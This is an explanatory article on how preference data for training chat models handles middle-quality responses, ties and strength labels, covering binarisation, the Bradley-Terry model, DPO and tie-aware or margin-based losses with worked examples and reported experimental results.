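# Graded and middle-quality responses in preference data compared with binary chosen-rejected pairs

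## Preference pairs, and what it means for a response to be in the middle

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further to give answers that suit its users. Much of this training uses preference data, which consists of judgements about which responses to a prompt are better than others. The prompt is what the user types, the response is what the model writes back, and the judge may be a person or another language model.

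A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), such binary choices are still the most common form of feedback, partly because they are easy to collect. But judges can often make finer judgments than a pair can record. They may find two responses equally good, or one only slightly better. They may also rank four responses, or score each out of five.

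Developers usually reduce these richer judgements to chosen-rejected pairs, a step called binarisation. This step drops some middle responses (those a judge neither clearly prefers nor clearly rejects) and labels others "rejected" even though the judge rather liked them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and they have proposed various methods that keep the finer judgements.

### From a prompt to a judgement

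*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. In the second phase, they have that model answer each prompt twice. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the two answers differ, and annotators say which one they prefer. The developers use these judgements to build a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. In the last phase, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

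The responses need not come from the model being trained. Builders of public datasets often collect them from many models to get both good and bad answers. Four of these datasets appear repeatedly in research on graded judgements.

- UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, drew from a pool of 17 models. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
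- HelpSteer2, from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added strength labels, which run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and leave out 0, so that annotators could not declare a tie.
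- HelpSteer3 extends the same strength scale to 40,476 comparisons on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks, with three to five annotators for each. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released the pairs whose labels average out to zero but did not train their reward models on them.
- For MultiPref, four annotators from a pool of 189 judged each of about 10,000 pairs, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). They could declare a tie, and otherwise had to mark their favourite as slightly or significantly better.

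The word "ordinal" has two opposite uses in this literature. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use it for labels with several ordered levels, such as "better", "slightly better" and "same", as opposed to binary labels. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use it for the binary labels themselves, as opposed to cardinal feedback, which gives a number for how much better one response is. So although Liu and colleagues argue for ordinal feedback and Whitfill and Slocum argue against it, both want labels that record more than a winner and a loser. The 2026 survey uses the word as Whitfill and Slocum do, applying it to binary choices, ranked lists and anything else that gives an order but no strength. The term "graded feedback" avoids this ambiguity and covers any label with more than two ordered levels.

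### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, developers need a link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a judge picks one of them. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. It gives every response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a single number, and says that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

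Here exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The difference in the last bracket is the reward gap. When the gap is zero, each response is equally likely to be preferred, and when it is large, the response with the higher reward is almost certain to be preferred.

Nobody can observe the true rewards, so the reward model has to estimate them. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. Write y⁺ for the chosen response in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

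−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences for that prompt unchanged, a known property of the preference model that Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. Pairs can therefore teach a reward model that one response is better than another, but not whether both are poor. Learning that requires an absolute anchor, a fixed point of comparison such as a reference answer or a set standard of quality.

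In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions about annotators under which the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Every response has a single fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair. (With a normal distribution instead, the result is the older Thurstone model.) Using one distribution for all pairs is a strong assumption, because it means that annotators split evenly only when the two responses are equally good.

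Sun and colleagues also point out that a response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, with one other response. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, where the public votes between the answers of competing language models, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A preference dataset with N responses has only N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate reward for each response. The reward model has to infer a response's score from features that the response shares with others.

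### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as the reinforcement-learning phase: a high average reward, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The language model that does best by this standard has a known form,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In this equation π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model answers prompt x with response y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. The number β sets the price of moving away from the starting model, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

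r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely training has made the response. The second term is very expensive to compute, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

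−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Training on this loss needs only the pairs and two copies of the language model, one of them frozen. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is larger the more the rejected response's implicit reward exceeds the chosen one's. The label therefore matters a good deal for a middle response, because the gradient lowers the log-probability of any response labeled "rejected", whether it was dreadful or a close second.

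### How four scores become one pair

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a small chat model with DPO on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt. To reduce these to a single pair, they averaged each response's four aspect scores, took the response with the highest mean as the chosen one, and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. The table applies this rule to invented scores for one prompt.

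| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | always chosen |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 | rejected or absent |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | rejected or absent |
| S | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | rejected or absent |

Four responses make six possible pairs, and the rule keeps one of them. If Q is drawn, the pair of P and Q goes into training. Their scores differ by only 0.25 points, but nothing in the training data distinguishes this pair from P and S, whose scores differ by 3.25. GPT-4 also rated Q much better than R and S, but that information is lost whichever response is drawn, because Q can enter only as the rejected response. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 comparison pairs in UltraFeedback, and keeping one pair per prompt leaves fewer than a fifth of them.

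Tunstall and colleagues considered taking the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, but preferred a random draw because it gave more diverse pairs and made the DPO task more challenging. If the top response were always paired with the bottom one, Q and R would never enter training. With a random draw, they can be used, but only as rejected responses. Other methods keep the full order, such as the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings.

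Strength labels go through a similar reduction. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama team at Meta had annotators for Llama 3 choose among four levels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". In training, the team treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the pairs with the lower two.

### Five senses of "in the middle"

Researchers mean different things by a "middling" response. The word can refer to rank, closeness, quality, disagreement, or a trade-off between virtues.

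If four responses are ranked P, Q, R, S from best to worst, Q and R are in the middle in the sense that they rank between two others. Whether a response is in the middle in this sense depends entirely on which other responses are on the list. Removing S would put R last, and adding two responses better than P to the original four would move P from first to third out of six.

P and Q are also nearly tied, and a second judge could easily reverse their order. A near tie is a property of the pair and doesn't show how good either response is. Wang and colleagues found many near ties when they built HelpSteer2-Preference. For each pair, they took the three labels that agreed best, discarded the pair if those labels differed by more than two points, and rounded the average to the nearest whole number. The result was zero for 22% of the remaining pairs. Because the scale had no 0, this could only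 happen within the two-point limit if all three annotators chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which response was better. The team excluded these pairs from training because they expected them to add noise. Tie models instead give "no preference" its own probability.

R is middling on an absolute scale because it scores three out of five on everything, regardless of which responses it is compared with. The middle of a scale isn't always the middle of the data. The average helpfulness score in HelpSteer2 is 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a response that scores 2 is below average. Equal scores don't always mean a tie, either. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

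A response can also be contested, with some people strongly for it and others strongly against. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two responses, 356 and 53 words long, to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Some annotators want the detail and others want the short answer. After setting aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the winner in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. When they read samples of these pairs to find the cause, differences over length were a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in a response in only 14% and 24%. The taxonomy in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study of annotator disagreement in language processing, distinguishes random from systematic variation because a model can learn only the systematic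 kind. Much of the disagreement Zhang and colleagues found looks systematic.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish strong disagreement from a near tie, because it treats an even split between annotators as equal rewards. In practice, a strongly contested pair tends to come out as a clear win, because developers usually reduce several labels to a majority verdict before training. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such verdicts and tested whether small reward gaps identified the strongly contested pairs. On both datasets the gaps did slightly worse than chance, and training on every individual label did not help. The filter used for HelpSteer2-Preference can also hide disagreement. It keeps the three labels that agree best, so if three annotators give a pair −2 and two give it 3, only the −2 labels remain and the pair looks like a firm, unanimous win.

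Finally, two responses may be incomparable, because each is better in one respect and worse in another. P beats Q on instruction-following and helpfulness, and Q beats P on honesty. P has the higher mean score only because the mean weights the four aspects equally. *Helpful or Safe?* has some evidence on how such weighting affects real data. It used three reward models to re-score 500 random pairs from the binarised UltraFeedback. Two general-purpose models agreed with the chosen-rejected order in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a model that scored only safety agreed in 45.2%, a little below chance. This suggests that a high score for overall quality is almost no guide to how a judge who puts safety first would rate the same response. It doesn't show that the labels favour unsafe responses, since 45% is close to chance and many of the sampled prompts probably raise no safety question.

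A small improvement to one response can distinguish a tie from incomparability. If two responses are tied, fixing a typo in one makes it the better response. But if a reader is torn between a cautious refusal and a useful but risky answer, fixing a typo in the refusal doesn't settle the choice. Incomparability also differs from contest, which requires at least two people who disagree, because one person can be torn.

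A response can be in the middle in one of the five senses but not in another. One of three excellent responses still ranks second, without being mediocre. If the alternatives are bad, a mediocre response may well be "chosen". A contested response can also have a middle rank on average without being anyone's second choice. Suppose two annotators rank X above Y above Z, and two others rank Z above Y above X. All three responses have an average rank of two, but only Y is ranked second by anyone. X and Z are each ranked first by half the annotators and last by the other half. Every pairwise comparison is tied at two against two, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, and the label "middle" would cover both a safe compromise and a response that half the users would hate.

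### Three responses with known rewards

An example with known rewards lets us check what each training method does with a middle response. Let A, B and C be three responses to one prompt, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. B ranks in the middle, but there is no uncertainty about its quality, which is one point below A and one point above C.

The reward gap between A and B is 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model A beats B with probability σ(1), or 73%. B beats C equally often. The gap between A and C is 2, so A beats C with probability σ(2), or 88%. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and multiplying them gives the odds for A over C, about 7.4 to 1. Under this model, we can therefore calculate how often A beats C from how often A beats B and B beats C, without ever comparing A and C directly.

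If many annotators compare A with C, about 12% of them pick C. Because of these dissenting labels, the average loss is lowest when the gap between A and C is exactly 2, so the reward model doesn't keep widening it. If the labels come instead from a fixed set of scores, as they do when developers binarise UltraFeedback, A beats both B and C every time. These labels don't show that B is closer to A than C is, unless the dataset also keeps the pair of B and C.

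Suppose that a developer keeps only the clearest comparison, A against C. The loss then has no term for B. Suppose also that A, B and C are the only possible responses, that the starting model gives each a third of the probability, and that β is 1. By the formula behind DPO, the best model for the true rewards gives A about 67%, B 24% and C 9%. But the pair of A and C fixes only the ratio between those two, 7.4 to 1. A model that gives B 90%, A 8.8% and C 1.2% has the same ratio and therefore the same loss, as does a model that never produces B but keeps that ratio. In a real language model, training also changes the probability of B, because B shares words and patterns with responses that do appear in the data. That change depends on how B resembles those responses, not on any judge's rating of B.

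## Ties: pairs in which neither response is better

Judges often decline to pick a winner when the labelling scheme lets them. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) found identical scores in 17.0% of all UltraFeedback pairs and in 12.1% of the pairs in its binarised version. People declared a tie in 29.4% of a published set of Chatbot Arena votes. Ties are most common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% for the pairs closest in strength.

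Ordinary DPO has no way to represent a tie, so developers who use it must either discard a tied pair or label one of the responses "chosen" anyway. Some newer losses assign ties their own probability, but whether that helps depends partly on why the judge declared a tie.

### Three reasons for a tie

The two responses may be equally good. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both right.

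A tie may also occur when one response is better by too little for the judge to notice or be able to record. Coarse scales produce many such ties. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models rating responses from 1 to 10 tend to give several candidates the same rating.

Two responses may also tie because they are incomparable rather than equal. Slightly improving one of them can reveal this, because if they had been equal, the improved response would now be better than the other. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a diner who finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier than the other. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but the diner still finds neither dessert tastier, so the sorbet and the original pie can't have been equally tasty.

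The small-improvement test works the same way for responses. Suppose a user who has just lost a job asks for help, and one response is a warm letter and the other a list of practical steps. An annotator can't choose between them. Someone then improves the letter, and the annotator agrees that the new draft is better than the old one but still can't choose between it and the list. If all of these judgments are correct, the original letter and the list were not equally good.

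Chang points out that the improvement must exceed the judge's margin of error. This is hard to ensure with text because two drafts of one letter share most of their words, so an annotator may notice the improvement when comparing the drafts but miss it when comparing the letter with a list. Philosophers also disagree about what the test proves. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang argues that such items are comparable through a fourth relation called "on a par". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than".

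This dispute matters less for training than the fact that a reward model gives each response a single score. Equal scores can represent equal quality, and nearly equal scores can represent a difference too small to notice, but no pair of scores can represent incomparability, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

A model that tolerates small gaps can still reproduce this pattern in some cases. If the letter scores 0.9, the improved letter 1.1 and the list 1, and annotators notice only gaps above 0.15, the scores reproduce all three judgements. But they attribute the tie to a gap too small to notice. Suppose a second improvement of the same size brings the letter to 1.3. If the annotator notices that improvement too and still can't choose between the letter and the list, the explanation fails, because no score for the list is within 0.15 of both 0.9 and 1.3. Under such a model,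 a plain tie label therefore means that the gap is small, whatever the annotator meant by it.

### What DPO does with a tied pair

Guo and colleagues give an example from the binarised UltraFeedback. The prompt is a question about what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses describe her as a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, but one also includes "Confidence: 95%". GPT-4 gave each an overall score of 8.5, yet the dataset labels the response with the confidence statement "chosen" and the other "rejected".

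DPO scales its update on a pair by σ(−d), where d is the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. This factor is always positive, so the update never changes direction. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so d is zero and the factor is 0.5. If d grows to 2, the factor falls to 0.12. Since the two responses contain the same facts, the model may well learn from this pair to state a confidence level.

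Across many tied pairs such updates can cancel out, provided that the labels are random. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to stop DPO from rewarding superficial features such as length. They alter a superficial feature of a preferred response, pair the two versions, and pick the "winner" by a coin toss. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss on such a pair is

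−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is lowest at a gap of zero. The average update shrinks the gap with a strength proportional to tanh(d/2), so a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both versions equally. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest gaps, or those with the largest estimated effect on the unwanted feature. In their experiments, such selections reduced reliance on superficial features about as much as random selections that contained more ties.

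Arbitrary labels on tied pairs aren't always random, however. If the tie-breaking rule favours longer responses, a model trained with DPO will learn to favour them too.

### Giving ties a probability

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with two statistical models that allow ties.

Rao and Kupper published the first of these in 1967. A judge perceives the reward gap d between responses y₁ and y₂ with some logistic noise, and names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α. The two win probabilities are then Bradley-Terry probabilities shifted by α:

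P(y₁ wins) = σ(d − α) and P(y₂ wins) = σ(−d − α).

A tie takes up the remaining probability. With ν = exp(α), the win probabilities are exp(d)/(exp(d) + ν) and 1/(1 + ν exp(d)). Subtracting both from one over a common denominator leaves only (ν² − 1)exp(d) in the numerator, so

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α).

If α is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns. (Adding more thresholds gives the ordered-logit model, which handles strength labels.)

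Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from two requirements instead of a threshold. The odds between the two wins must stay exp(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability of a tie must be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Let p be the probability that y₂ wins. Then y₁ wins with probability p·exp(d), and a tie has probability 2c·p·exp(d/2), where the constant c sets how common ties are. The three must add up to one, which fixes p and gives

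P(y₁ wins) = 1/[1 + exp(−d) + 2c exp(−d/2)] and P(tie) = 2c exp(−d/2) · P(y₁ wins).

Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which requires α = log 3 and c = 1. The table shows the resulting probabilities, rounded to two decimals.

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: win | tie | loss | Davidson: win | tie | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
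| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

For A and C, the responses with true rewards 2 and 0, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that A wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. As the reward gap grows, ties become rare much faster under Rao-Kupper than under Davidson, which still predicts ties in about one in five comparisons at a gap of 4.

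### The losses and their gradients

To turn either model into a training loss, Chen and colleagues take minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed label and insert DPO's implicit rewards into the gap. DPO-RK, the Rao-Kupper version, has the loss

−log σ(d − α) for a clear pair, and

−log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1) for a tied pair.

In the Davidson version, DPO-D, the two losses are

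log[1 + exp(−d) + 2c exp(−d/2)] for a clear pair, and

log[1 + exp(−d) + 2c exp(−d/2)] + d/2 − log(2c) for a tied pair.

Guo and colleagues also start from Rao and Kupper's threshold. They call their model the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model (TOBT), and the DPO loss they build on it Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO). For a clear pair, the TODO loss is −log σ(d − α), and for a tied pair it is

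−log { (exp(2α) − 1) / [(1 + exp(d + α))(1 + exp(−d + α))] }.

This is the DPO-RK loss written differently, because 1/(1 + exp(d + α)) equals σ(−d − α). The two teams use different thresholds. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives two equally good responses a 24% chance of tying.

With a tie label, the two responses about Ninette de Valois would have a different effect on training. At a gap of zero the gradient of either tied loss is zero, so the model leaves both responses alone. Suppose that other training data has taught it to favour the response with the confidence statement by a gap of 2. Gradient descent on the DPO-RK loss then lowers the log-probability of that response and raises that of the other, scaled by

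σ(α + d) − σ(α − d),

which is 0.67 for α = log 3. DPO-D pushes in the same direction with a factor of 0.23. If the gap were −2, both updates would reverse. Ordinary DPO, given the arbitrary label, would go on widening the gap of 2 with a factor of 0.12.

The threshold also affects clear pairs, so DPO-RK and TODO differ from DPO even on data without ties. At a gap of zero, DPO-RK with α = log 3 scales its update by 0.75, whereas DPO scales it by 0.5, because DPO-RK requires the chosen response to win by a margin.

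### What ties did in the experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the losses on translation from Chinese to English. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter language model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and ordinary DPO used the higher-scoring one as the winner. After training, the team measured reward gaps on 3,980 new pairs of each kind. With β at 0.1, the means and standard deviations were as follows.

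| Loss and training pairs | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The standard deviation of 13.2 in the first row means that the model assigned a near-certain preference to one translation in most tied pairs. The mean gap is only 0.7 because these preferences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. DPO-RK reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 while keeping a clear gap between good and bad translations. When Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper probabilities to sort the new pairs into wins and ties, the DPO-RK model sorted 73.1% correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model trained by DPO on clear pairs only.

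The translations themselves improved much less. The starting model scored 61.6 on BLEURT, and DPO on clear pairs raised this to 67.1. (One DPO run reached 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the references.) Adding ties to DPO lowered the best score to 66.6. Both tie-aware losses brought it back to 67.1 and changed the model less than DPO on clear pairs did. Chen and colleagues measured this change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the trained model's outputs have the same probabilities as before. DPO reached 67.1 at a divergence of 29, DPO-RK at 12 and DPO-D at 13.

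A summarisation experiment gave similar results. The team used a model trained by DPO to find the closest pair of summaries for each prompt, and treated those pairs as ties. The best models beat human-written summaries in 71.5% of comparisons after DPO on clear pairs, 69.5% after DPO with ties, 68.0% after DPO-RK and 71.5% after DPO-D. With only 256 summaries per figure, the sampling error is nearly three points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. At a similar divergence from the starting model, about 10 to 12, DPO-RK won 68.0% and DPO on clear pairs won 63.7%. The labels on the tied pairs seem to have been arbitrary, because ordinary DPO did no worse when the team swapped winner and loser in all of them, winning 60.9% rather than 58.6% at the same β.

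Guo and colleagues tested TODO on the chat models Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. Each training set had 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0 to 30% had equal scores, so ties replaced clear pairs instead of adding to them. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before preference training, Mistral scored 69.33 and Llama 71.06.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
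|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO beats DPO in every row, but most of the benefit seems to come from the margin on clear pairs. Its largest lead, nearly five points on Mistral, comes from the training set without ties, where the losses differ only in that margin. Adding ties raised TODO's score by at most 0.15 points, and on Mistral, a training set with 30% ties lowered it by more than three points.

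The best evidence that training on ties helps comes from human votes. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on Chatbot Arena data and measured how often it predicted the winner in 1,500 new pairs. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, accuracy rose from 76.80% to 78.47% with TODO and fell from 77.47% to 76.33% with DPO. On UltraFeedback, where the ties come from GPT-4's scores, a 20% share of ties lowered accuracy with both TODO and DPO. The sampling error of each figure is about one point, so the gain on human votes is promising but small.

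These TODO figures match the team's runs with α at 0.1, a threshold at which equally good responses would tie only 5% of the time. People tie far more often than that, so α served here as a tuning parameter, not an estimate of how people judge. Some runs with α at 0.8 or 1.2 diverged. Chen and colleagues' runs did not diverge at 1.10, perhaps because their β was at least four times the 0.01 that Guo and colleagues used. With β at 0.01, a model has to change its probabilities enormously to open a reward gap of 1.

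### Can reward models recognise a tie?

RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, has a subset called Ties with 102 prompts that have many correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The score combines two checks. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. Correct answers don't need equal scores, so a reward model that gives three correct colours 5, 4 and 3 and no wrong answer more than 0 passes both checks, since the margin is at least 3 and the spread is 2. Malik and colleagues want the reward for being right to outweigh any reward for saying "red" instead of "green", so that training doesn't make correct answers less varied.

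In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the 21 leading models scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on Ties. The model with the highest overall average, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.2. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on ordinary chosen-rejected pairs. One based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined. The same combination raised a model based on Tulu 3 8B SFT only to 60.6. So a Bradley-Terry model can learn to treat equivalent answers alike without tie labels in its training data, though this depends heavily on its base model and data.

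The subset covers ties between equally correct responses, which are the easiest to verify, and provides little evidence about the letter and the list. Some researchers leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes it because its format doesn't fit an evaluation with one chosen and three rejected responses.

### Discarding ties or modelling them

For ordinary DPO, discarding ties is the sensible default. Chen and colleagues found that adding them lowered task performance at nearly every distance from the starting model, and arbitrarily labeling one tied response as better can train the model on a preference that doesn't exist. The choice is harder when a tie-aware loss is available.

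The effect of discarding ties depends on how people produce them. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes still follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the developer loses data but the estimated gaps stay correct on average. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the estimated gaps are too large. For example, at a true gap of 2, A beats C in 94% of the votes that name a winner, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes would estimate a gap of 2.8. In comparisons between whole models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that small margins in Chatbot Arena shrink when ties count as half a vote for each side, so dropping ties makes close competitors look easier to tell apart.

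Counting a tie as half a win for each response is also a simple alternative to a new loss function, but it doesn't reliably help. *RENEW* (2026) compares it with excluding ties, for models that predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles. The differences were small and inconsistent, and most were within the margin of error.

On current evidence, modelling ties is worthwhile mainly for developers who want reward gaps they can interpret or a model that stays close to its starting point. It has done little to improve output quality. These results come mostly from ties that a metric or another model identified, and human judges may declare ties for other reasons.

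Incomparable responses are the difficult case. Chen and colleagues note that if people are evenly split on a pair, the ideal DPO model keeps the starting model's ratio between the two responses' probabilities, and they prove the same for DPO-D. A developer wants this for "red" and "green", but when the pair is a cautious refusal and a useful but risky answer, the starting model's probabilities determine which one users see. Selecting the ties with the largest gaps could make this worse in human-labelled data, because a large gap may mean that the annotator was torn between two very different responses. Annotation forms could offer "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate answers, and developers could then apply the tie loss only to pairs marked "equally good".

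## Strength labels: how much better one response is

Tie labels mark pairs whose responses differ little or not at all. Strength labels grade the remaining pairs by how much better one response is, so they can show whether the rejected response was nearly as good or much worse.

The meaning of each level depends on the annotation instructions. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting, and only if both responses were equally correct and followed the prompt equally well. "Much better" covered cases such as a correct answer against an incorrect one. The levels therefore partly reflect the kind of difference as well as its size. Wang and colleagues also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if they saw no other difference, so some "slightly better" labels are ties broken by length.

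### Four ways to put the label into a loss

As before, d is the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. A gradient descent step on the plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), widens the gap in proportion to σ(−d), as with DPO. We call this factor the push. For any loss, the push is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to d, so a positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

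A **margin** is a number m subtracted from the gap d. The loss becomes −log σ(d − m), with a push of σ(m − d). The Llama 2 team at Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better" (reported in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The team found that the margin can make a helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that are easy to tell apart (reported in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025).

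**A weight** w multiplies the whole loss for a pair, giving −w log σ(d), whose gradient with respect to d has magnitude w σ(−d). Wang and colleagues introduced this version with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times.

**A soft target** replaces the certain win with a probability p. The loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

and the push is p − σ(d). Apple's team used this for its foundation models, and Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example of suitable targets for the four levels. MMPO (margin matching preference optimization) uses soft targets inside DPO.

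**An offset** is a margin in the DPO loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduces ODPO, whose loss is −log σ(d − Δ), where d is here the gap between implicit rewards. The paper usually sets Δ to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' quality scores.

The table compares the losses on two pairs, each with a current gap of 2. The ODPO losses are based on assumed score differences of 1 point for the "slightly better" pair and 3 points for the "significantly better" pair.

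| Loss | Settings (slightly, significantly) | Push, slightly better | Push, significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | none | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | m = 1, 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weight | w = 1, 3 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Soft target | p = 0.75, 0.95 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| ODPO offset | Δ = 0, 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

All four methods push harder on the "significantly better" pair, but they differ widely on the "slightly better" pair. There, the margin more than doubles the plain push. The soft target reverses it, because a gap of 2 implies that the chosen response wins 88% of the time, and the target is only 75%. Of these methods, only the soft target can correct a model that has come to score a slightly worse response as much worse.

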